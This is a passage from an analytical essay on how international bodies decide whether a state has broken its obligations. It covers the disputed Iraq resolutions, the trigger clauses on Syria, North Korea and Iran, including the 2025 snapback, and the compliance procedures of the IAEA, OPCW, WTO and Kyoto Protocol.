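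The strikes are weak evidence of an accepted rule. By the Justice Department's own account, eight of the Council's fifteen members spoke against them, including China and Russia. The Council did not condemn the strikes, but the United States or Britain could have vetoed any condemnation.

The episode explains why negotiators fought over the words "material breach" in 2002. Taft and Buchwald recall that French officials called the phrase a "hidden trigger". The sponsors got it into paragraph 1 of Resolution 1441, and so obtained the finding that the Council had refused them in 1998.

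### How to read a Council resolution

Whether that finding was enough depends on how to interpret the rest of Resolution 1441. Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, with its drafting history as a supplementary guide. These rules apply to Council resolutions only by analogy. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that consent to it, a resolution of the fifteen-member Council can bind every UN member, including states that had no part in drafting it.

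In its 1971 *Namibia* opinion, which Brollowski uses as a guide, the International Court of Justice looked at a resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and all other relevant circumstances. In its 2010 Kosovo opinion, the Court added that the Vienna rules "may provide guidance" but that other factors matter too. It listed several in the same paragraph, including members' statements at the time of adoption, other resolutions on the same subject, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states. Orakhelashvili nevertheless finds the Court's statement obscure and complains that the Court did not identify the other factors.

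Goldsmith's argument from what the Council left out of Resolution 1441 is weak under either approach. He pointed out that France and Russia had tried and failed to get a text requiring a further decision. But Orakhelashvili notes that, under the *Namibia* opinion, rejecting a proposal does not mean supporting its opposite. Brollowski observes that the Council did not adopt the sponsors' "all necessary means" either, so the rejected drafts support neither side. She also examines the Council's earlier use of the word "consider". In 1993 it undertook to consider further measures against Haiti's military rulers, but the authority to use force against them came from a later decision, in 1994, that expressly granted it. This does not prove that considering obliges the Council to decide.

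The critics' main textual argument is that revival gives paragraphs 4 and 12 no function. Orakhelashvili argues that if the Council had already authorized force, it had no reason to discuss whether force was appropriate, and if it had not, only a collective decision could authorize it. Britain could answer that the discussion gave the Council a chance to choose another course, and that governments had to wait for that discussion before acting. But this gives the paragraphs only a very small function, because the United States or Britain could have vetoed any decision to give Iraq more time. On the British reading, either country could therefore have kept the authorization to use force in place.

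Lobel and Ratner would avoid this result by reading authorizations to use force narrowly. They argue that if members adopt vague language so that each can keep its own interpretation, the narrower reading should prevail unless clear evidence shows that the Council intended more. They base this rule on the Charter, which treats force as a last resort to be used in the common interest. A broad reading is also hard to undo, because an authorization without an end date lasts until the Council withdraws it, and any permanent member can veto the withdrawal. The lawyer David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto".

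Anthony D'Amato, another American lawyer, objected that it was unrealistic to demand unambiguous authorization from a body that works through politics and acquiescence. Byers saw the deliberate ambiguity of Resolution 1441 as a pragmatic way to preserve the rules on force "for better days". The narrow reading is a proposed presumption, not a settled rule, but it fits the Charter better than a reading that lets two members do what the other thirteen did not agree to.

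The finding of breach in Resolution 1441 is the most secure of the five premises, because the Council stated it explicitly. The weakest are that the 1990 authority survived the formal ceasefire as a means of enforcing disarmament, and that it returned to individual governments without a vote. The sponsors also asked for a second resolution and failed to get it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal Yes, Lawless Not So Fast* (2003) judged that this had weakened their argument politically. Taft and Buchwald answered that Washington had wanted the vote as a show of resolve, and that failing to get it did not reduce what the Council had already authorized. Their answer is legally correct if the Council had in fact authorized the war.

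### Why no court settled it

A Dutch inquiry gave the clearest official answer. The Netherlands had supported the invasion politically, and its government had relied on the same resolutions as Britain. In January 2010 a commission under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, concluded that the war had no adequate mandate in international law. It accepted that Resolution 1441 was ambiguous in places, but held that nobody could reasonably read it as letting individual states use force without the Council's authorization. The commission was not a court, and its conclusion was not legally binding. Sir John Chilcot, whose Iraq Inquiry did not rule on legality, said that only a properly constituted and internationally recognized court could resolve the question.

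No such court heard the case. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against the United States without US consent. The General Assembly could have asked the Court for an advisory opinion, as the Security Council had done over Namibia, but it never did. The International Criminal Court has had jurisdiction over the crime of aggression only since 2018, and that jurisdiction does not cover earlier acts.

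National judges mostly declined to rule on the war. In 2002 a federal court in the United States dismissed a suit to stop it, partly because the court considered the matter a political question for the elected branches. In December of that year the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked the High Court in London to declare that Resolution 1441 did not authorize force. The judges refused to interpret the resolution, because the case raised no question of domestic law and a ruling might damage Britain's foreign relations.

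In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court heard the disciplinary case of an army major who had refused to work on software that he feared would support the Iraq war. The court expressed serious doubts about the war's legality and ruled in the major's favour, but it had no jurisdiction over the governments that had decided Iraq was in breach.

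## What happened when later Council resolutions set triggers?

After the invasion of Iraq, the Security Council kept adopting resolutions that threatened consequences for non-compliance. Three of them, on Syria, North Korea and Iran, handled the trigger differently. All three passed unanimously, as Resolution 1441 had.

| | Syria: Resolution 2118 (2013) | North Korea: Resolution 2397 (2017) | Iran: Resolution 2231 (2015) |
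|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Non-compliance", including any use of chemical weapons in Syria | A nuclear test, or a launch that has or helps to develop intercontinental range | A notice of what a participant in the nuclear deal "believes constitutes significant non-performance" |
| Determiner | Nobody named | Nobody named | The participant that sends the notice |
| Consequence | Unspecified measures under Chapter VII | Tighter limits on petroleum exports to North Korea | Return of the earlier sanctions |
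| Default rule if the Council adopts nothing | No measures | No measures | Sanctions return after 30 days |
| Main later vote | February 2017, on sanctions: 9 for, 3 against, 3 abstaining (vetoed) | May 2022, on sanctions: 13 for, 2 against (vetoed) | September 2025, on keeping sanctions lifted: 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining (sanctions returned) |

### Syria: investigators who could name the culprit

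On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and on 27 September the Council made it binding in Resolution 2118. In paragraph 21, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Council "decides, in the event of non-compliance with this resolution", to impose measures under Chapter VII. Non-compliance included "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria.

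This wording sounds firmer than the "serious consequences" of Resolution 1441, but the measures could be anything from a travel ban to air strikes, and the Council would need another resolution to choose among them. The Council also didn't say who would decide whether Syria had failed to comply. It asked the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, to report every month and to report non-compliance jointly with the UN Secretary-General. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, agreed to meet within 24 hours of any reported delay and consider referring it to the Security Council. None of these reports would oblige the Security Council to act.

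Ministers interpreted the text differently on the evening they adopted it. Laurent Fabius of France said the Council would judge whether Syria was keeping its commitments. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII measures. Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, stressed that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII that night and that violations must be "100 per cent proven". The resolution does not set that standard of proof, which few investigations in a war zone could meet.

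The resolution still achieved a good deal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors and had shipped the last of them abroad by the end of June 2014. But reports of chlorine bombs began that spring. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed that chlorine was being used as a weapon but had no mandate to say who was using it. Paragraph 21 covered use by "anyone", so, read literally, it applied even if the attacker wasn't identified. Sanctions need a target, however, and the Syrian government and the rebels blamed each other.

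In August 2015 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". The investigators could establish facts, such as who had dropped a particular bomb, but the Council kept the determination under paragraph 21 for itself. In 2016 the investigators attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard gas attack to Islamic State.

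On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States asked the Council to impose sanctions on 21 Syrian officials and organizations and to ban the supply of helicopters to the government. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum required, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted against it. Russia disputed the evidence and argued that sanctions would damage the peace talks in Geneva. China thought it too early to act while investigations continued.

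Five weeks later, a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States held the Syrian government responsible and, without authorization from the Council, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attacking aircraft had used.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism was still studying that attack when its mandate came up for renewal. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators reported that they were confident the Syrian government was responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the air base. These gaps weakened the evidence, although the investigators had considered the town too dangerous to visit. In November Russia vetoed two more proposals to renew the mandate, including a Japanese one for thirty days, and the mechanism closed. The Council never imposed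 measures under paragraph 21.

The veto had therefore blocked both the consequence and further findings of fact. Because the Council had given its investigators a limited term, one permanent member could end their work by vetoing an extension. If their mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes and the agreement of the other permanent members to end it.

### North Korea: an event nobody disputed

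In November 2017 North Korea tested the Hwasong-15, a missile with enough range to reach the mainland United States. The Council responded on 22 December by unanimously adopting Resolution 2397 (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 2397 (2017)*, 2017). In paragraph 28 the Council decided that, if North Korea carried out another nuclear test or launched another missile of intercontinental range, it "will take action to restrict further" the export of petroleum to the country. A launch that helped to develop such a missile would also trigger this commitment.

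This clause is much more precise than the Syrian one. Other countries can detect a nuclear test with seismographs and track a missile by radar, so they don't need North Korea's permission to establish what happened. The Council also specified the kind of consequence.

North Korea fairly clearly met the trigger in paragraph 28 when it launched a missile on 24 March 2022. It described the missile as the new Hwasong-17, while South Korean officials suspected that it was another Hwasong-15. The difference did not matter for paragraph 28, since both missiles have intercontinental range. By late May the United States had counted six launches of intercontinental missiles that year. It asked the Council to lower the annual limit on crude oil from four million barrels to three million, and the limit on refined products from 500,000 barrels to 375,000.

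China and Russia vetoed the draft on 26 May, while the other thirteen members voted for it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) summarizes what each government said. Linda Thomas-Greenfield of the United States argued that the Council could honour its 2017 decision only by adopting a resolution, and Ireland and Japan also cited that decision. Zhang Jun of China replied that sanctions would not solve the problem and that the United States had not responded to North Korea's conciliatory steps of 2018. He wanted a presidential statement instead. Vassily Nebenzia of Russia called tighter sanctions inhumane. In that summary, neither Zhang nor Nebenzia denied the launches or claimed that they fell outside the 2017 trigger.

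Both countries had voted for Resolution 2397. In their defence, the situation had changed in five years, notably with North Korea's COVID-19 outbreak, and a government may reasonably doubt that cutting North Korea's permitted oil imports by a quarter will change its weapons policy. But the Council had written that it "will" act, not that it would reconsider. It had no way to enforce that promise. One could argue that the duty to carry out the Council's decisions includes voting as promised, but no procedure counts a vote that a member refuses to cast. The Council had also set no deadline and no minimum cut, so a government could always claim that it might act later.

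Over Syria, the vetoing governments disputed the evidence or called it incomplete. The North Korea resolution was also vetoed, although the governments that blocked it had no such objection to the evidence. Better evidence may make a veto more politically damaging. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate after every veto, and Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) noted that it would discuss the North Korea veto on 8 June. The debate made both governments explain themselves to the whole membership but could not reverse the vote.

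### Iran: thirty days to stop the sanctions

Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015, before the North Korean resolution, deals with the veto directly. It endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Council's earlier sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps under the deal.

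The United States wanted those sanctions to come back if Iran cheated, without giving Russia or China the chance to block them. The solution was snapback, in which the sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the procedure, which runs as follows:

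- Day 0: a participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
- Day 10: if no Council member has yet submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must submit one.
- Day 30: this is the last day for a vote on the draft, which needs nine votes and no veto. The process stops if the state that gave notice reports by then that the issue has been resolved.
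- Midnight Greenwich Mean Time after day 30: if the Council has not adopted the draft, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again, unless the Council decides otherwise.

A permanent member that sends the notice can veto the draft and so bring the sanctions back alone, even if the other fourteen Council members want to keep them lifted. It only has to state that it believes Iran committed a significant violation of the deal, not prove it, and the resolution does not define "significant". The Council promised to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from the deal's advisory board, but neither can stop the countdown to the sanctions' return.

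The procedure could lead only to sanctions on Iran, even if Iran, which is also a participant, gave notice that another participant had not kept its commitments. Iran's own remedy was to stop performing, and in paragraph 13 the Council noted Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so.

The deal had its own dispute process, in which a joint commission, foreign ministers and a three-person advisory board could examine a complaint over about five weeks. The resolution only "encourages" participants to use this process. Even with those five weeks, snapback was far faster than the Vienna Convention's conciliation procedure, which could take more than two years. Resolution 2231 and the snapback procedure would both expire on 18 October 2025 unless someone used snapback first.

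### Was the United States still a participant?

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, in a memorandum whose title began "Ceasing U.S. Participation". Iran started to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance.

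American lawyers relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". The Council had never amended the list, and the list contains no provision removing a country that leaves the deal. Britain, France and Germany answered that the United States had stopped being a participant when it announced that it was ceasing to participate. Lavrov cited the *Namibia* opinion, in which the International Court of Justice reasoned that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them.

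The wording gives some support to the American reading, but that reading would let a state abandon every duty under an agreement and still enforce it against others. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the notice, but the resolution gave no one authority to rule on their objection.

Indonesia held the Council's presidency that month. Its ambassador said that, without consensus among the members, he was not in a position to take further action. Niger took over in September and did not submit a draft either, so the Council never voted. The United States held that this made no difference, because the sanctions would return whenever the Council failed to adopt a resolution. It announced on 19 September that they were back. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Council that he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had begun. Almost no other government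 applied the sanctions, and the Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

Because the consequence was automatic, the argument had shifted entirely to whether the notice was valid. The diplomats and officials who would have had to carry out the procedure settled that question in practice by declining to start it.

### The European notice of August 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025. All three had stayed in the deal, so the objection that had stopped the United States did not apply to them. It was also easy to show that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%, but the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

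The three governments could not wait until late September, because the thirty days would then run past the resolution's expiry in October, when Russia was also due to hold the Council's presidency. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

On 19 September, day 22, South Korea, as Council president, called a vote on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same count. The old resolutions applied again from midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

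Each draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed without a veto. The outcome still depended on the reversed default. If the nine governments had needed a resolution to reimpose the sanctions, they would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia and China could have vetoed it, as they did with resolutions on Syria and North Korea.

Iran, Russia and China then challenged the notice itself. Iran argued, according to the Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*, that the three European governments had no standing to invoke the procedure because they had broken their own commitments under the deal. In October 2023, for example, they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. Iran and its supporters also complained that the three had never completed the deal's dispute process. The Europeans replied that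 they had opened it in January 2020.

The wording favours the Europeans. The Council only encouraged participants to use the dispute process, and it required a participant to believe there had been significant non-performance, not to have a faultless record itself. Iran's stronger argument comes from general law and resembles the *Namibia* reasoning that Lavrov had used against Washington. But to apply that reasoning, somebody would have to decide who broke the deal first and whether each later violation was a justified response, and snapback was supposed to make such a ruling unnecessary.

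There is no middle position on the legal effect. If the notice was valid, paragraph 9 cancelled the expiry of Resolution 2231, and the old sanctions continue until the Council votes to lift them. If it was invalid, the resolution and all its measures expired on 18 October 2025. Making sanctions return by default meant that a veto could not block them, but the dispute shifted to who may send the notice and whether it was valid. The Council could have prevented part of this dispute by requiring the sender to be taking part in the deal on the day of its notice, or by making the dispute process an explicit condition. It would still have needed somebody to rule on Iran's objection before the thirty days ran out.

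### Sanctions that only some governments recognize

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles. The European Union and Britain brought back their own matching sanctions within days, and Japan and Turkey froze assets. UN Secretary-General Guterres had declined to act on the American notice in 2020, but after the European notice in 2025 he proposed members for the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions.

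A year later, Russia and China still denied that snapback had taken place. *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes Nebenzia calling the Council's sanctions committee for Iran "illegitimate". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the Council's consideration of the nuclear issue had ended with Resolution 2231. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions bind every UN member.

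The Iran sanctions committee formally exists again, but The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) described it in September as largely paralysed, with no chair. The Council never approved Guterres's candidates for the expert panel. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so Russia and China can also block decisions there.

On 10 September, the day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council, members voted by eleven to two, with two abstentions, to put the matter on the agenda. Russia and China voted against, but decisions about the agenda are procedural and cannot be vetoed. On 17 September the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. The vote totals were the same, but Russia and China could veto this proposal, so it failed.

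The reversed default covered only the return of the sanctions. Every later decision needed to make them work fell under the ordinary voting rule, so the governments that rejected the notice could block it. After the veto, Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the Council had lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Without that reporting, it is also hard to establish how widely states apply the sanctions. Locetta accused the vetoing governments of protecting their own prohibited dealings with Iran, a charge the panel could have investigated.

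The sanctions had not restored the inspections either. Iran had not given the IAEA access to its nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed some of them, and by September 2026 a new war in Iran had lasted more than six months. France said it would study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. The Associated Press reported that one possibility was a monitoring team outside the Council that would include France, Germany, Britain and the United States, modelled on the arrangement set up after Russia vetoed the North Korea expert panel in 2024. France, Germany and Britain had sent the notice whose validity Russia, China and Iran dispute.

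## How do treaties with a named determiner reach a finding?

The IAEA's Board of Governors can declare a state in breach even if Russia and China vote against, because none of its 35 member governments has a veto and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the WTO and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also have bodies that can decide whether a member has broken the rules. These bodies have usually found it harder to give their findings practical effect than to reach them.

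### The IAEA: failing to verify is enough

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and admit its inspectors, under a safeguards agreement. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens if a state breaks that agreement. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for nuclear materials back. The agency's full membership can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote, but only the Security Council can impose anything harsher.

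The IAEA Statute gives inspectors the task of "determining whether there is compliance", but the consequences depend on the Board's finding, so the Board is the determiner. In practice the agency's staff usually describe a state's failures and leave the word "non-compliance" to the Board, much as Blix left "material breach" to the Security Council.

Inspectors are unlikely to catch a state building a bomb. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets the Board report a state to the Council if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. According to a history of the negotiations quoted in Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022), the Board can act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". Before acting, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

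Paragraph 19 settles in advance whether missing evidence counts against the inspected state, a question that divided governments over Iraq. But it applies only to reporting a state, not to declaring that the state diverted material. Carlson argues that such a declaration requires evidence that makes diversion more likely than not. He is also surprised that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition. He thinks it should mean a material breach, since a lesser one would not deserve the Security Council's attention.

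### Iran in 2005 and 2025

In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed parts of its nuclear programme, including uranium enrichment, for 18 years. The Board made no finding for almost two years, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran over suspending enrichment. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and the Board declared it in non-compliance the following month. Inspectors had established most of the relevant facts long before, so the timing of the Board's decision depended more on the negotiations than on the evidence.

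The second finding came on 12 June 2025. For years the agency had been asking Iran to explain traces of man-made uranium at undeclared sites. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over these sites amounted to non-compliance. It added that, in the terms of paragraph 19, the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

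The agency had concluded that three of the places belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the uranium, mixed it with declared material or was still keeping it outside inspection. Iran maintained that it had declared everything. The Board expressed concern about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not base its finding on that stock and did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

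AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the non-compliance resolution. The table compares the Board's votes in the two rounds.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
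| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China abstained on the finding in 2005 and voted for the report in 2006. Later that year the Council began imposing sanctions. Twenty years later both governments voted against Iran's referral. The Board could still reach its decision, but it could expect little from the Council.

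A finding of breach can lend support to an action that the determiner neither chose nor controls. In June 2025 the Board put off deciding when to report to the Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Board's finding did not authorize the attack and probably did not cause it, since Israel had been planning it for months, but Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said a few days after the vote that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

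Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes. In September it accepted a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the arrangement in November, after the Board again demanded information about its uranium. By June 2026 the Board was also objecting, in the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared uranium for a year. In the same resolution, the Board recalled its 2025 finding and repeated the words of paragraph 19.

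The Board needed another resolution to report Iran to the Council, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and adopted it 15 months after the finding. Russia, China and Iran jointly objected that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The objection is weak because, under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance. The delay is harder to reconcile with the Statute than the report is, although the Statute sets no deadline.

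Iran had a better argument about the lost access. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) also quotes Iran's ambassador, who called safe access "materially impossible" during the war. Paragraph 19 covers any inability to verify, whatever the cause, so another country's bombing could help to meet the test.

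But the attacks don't explain everything, since the 2025 finding concerned conduct before them. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran had also withheld information and access at every unbombed facility except the Bushehr power plant, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). In November the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and suggested a gradual return, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that no technical obstacle remained. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

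### South Korea and Egypt: breaches without a finding

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but had enriched some of it to 77%, far above any level Iran had admitted to by then. The agency also learned that South Korean scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Around the same time, inspectors found that Egypt had not declared some of its uranium or some small experiments with uranium and thorium.

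The Board made no finding of non-compliance against either country. In November 2004 it expressed serious concern about South Korea but noted that the quantities were small, that the experiments appeared to have stopped and that the government was cooperating. It discussed Egypt in March 2005 and left the matter with the inspectors.

The Board had good reasons to treat Iran more severely, since Iran had concealed a much larger programme for much longer and had obstructed the inspectors. But South Korea was an American ally, and the Board's leniency made it easier for Iran to complain of double standards. Article XII.C covers "any non-compliance" and has no exception for small quantities. The Board could spare South Korea only because the Board alone decides what it "finds". *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lists the Board's formal finding as a separate step after the inspectors' report,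 and calls for clarity about what non-compliance is.

The Board could also have made a finding without seeking punishment. Carlson counts six states that the agency had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's new government had itself revealed what the previous regime had done, and Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programme, so the Board reported both to the Council for information only. If it had treated South Korea and Egypt the same way, it would have applied one standard to every state while still varying the consequences.

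### Chemical weapons: three-quarters to stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 elected members, or 31, decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, and a divided or inactive Council cannot stop the inspection. The inspected state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), although it can negotiate over what the inspectors see inside the site.

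The inspectors report what they found, and the Executive Council decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. A finding of non-compliance needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28. A government can therefore prevent a finding against itself if fourteen members withhold their votes, although fourteen are not enough to keep the inspectors out.

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention made it very hard to block a challenge inspection, but a state has to request one, and none is known to have done so since the convention came into force in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not use such procedures when the suspect has a powerful patron.

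After Russia's vetoes closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism in November 2017, Britain proposed that the OPCW itself identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. But the proposal needed just a two-thirds majority of the OPCW members voting, and they approved it in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24.

The resulting Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. It concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This standard is much lower than the "100 per cent proven" that Lavrov had demanded in 2013. The team also said that it had no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance.

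The political bodies took the next steps. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities involved in the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. The United States voted for the suspension, although it had insisted during the negotiations that the organisation should not vote on compliance.

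The OPCW's members had investigated and decided on the breach without facing a Security Council veto, but sanctions could still be vetoed. The convention lets members restrict a violator's rights, recommend collective measures to each other and refer grave cases to the Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members.

### The WTO: a ban on judging alone

Article 23 of the WTO's dispute rules takes away the right that the arbitrators in the Air Service case recognized in 1978. A member must bring a case rather than decide for itself that another member has violated a WTO agreement, and it may not retaliate without authorization.

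Three panellists normally hear a WTO dispute. They make what the rules call an objective assessment of both the facts and the law, so they don't have to send their factual findings to a separate political body for judgment. Their report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts it. Under the earlier GATT system, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since the WTO began in 1995, members adopt a report unless all of them object, including the government that won.

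The same rule applies to retaliation if the losing party does not comply. Arbitrators can first limit the retaliation to the damage done. In 2019 they allowed the United States to impose countermeasures worth about $7.5 billion a year over European subsidies to Airbus.

Section 301 of the US Trade Act required American officials to decide whether other countries were violating trade agreements, by deadlines that could fall before the WTO procedure had finished. The European Communities complained, and a panel reported in 1999 that the law's wording appeared to reserve the right to make these decisions before the WTO had ruled, which Article 23 prohibits. The panel still found no violation, because the United States had committed to wait for WTO rulings.

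A government that lost before a panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Appointments to it still required consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked all of them. American officials complained that the judges invented obligations and missed deadlines. By December 2019 only one member remained, so the body could no longer hear appeals. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it.

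The United States did this after a panel ruled in 2020 against its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods. India and Indonesia have appealed in the same way after losing cases. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this does not help in disputes with governments that have not joined the agreement. As with the Iran sanctions after snapback, the reversed default covered the main decision but not the appointments the system needs to work.

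### Kyoto: a penalty fixed in advance

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures and referred problems to a compliance committee. Its enforcement branch had ten members, who served as individuals, not as government representatives. If they could not agree, they could decide by a three-quarters majority of those voting. That majority had to include most of the members from countries with emission limits and most from countries without them.

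The test for excess emissions was numerical. The governments had fixed the penalties in advance, so nobody had to vote on them once the branch had established the excess. For every tonne above its limit, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. If it was allowed 100 million tonnes and emitted 110 million, it would lose 13 million. A country over its limit would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could no longer sell emission allowances to other countries.

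The branch worked well on lesser matters. In April 2008 it found that Greece's system for counting emissions did not meet the requirements, and suspended Greece from emissions trading. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights that November. The branch made similar findings against Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others. These governments wanted to trade, so suspension gave them a reason to correct the problem.

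The branch never got to rule on the emissions of Canada, which missed its limit by the widest margin of any country. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 Canada gave the one year's notice the protocol required for withdrawal. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended.

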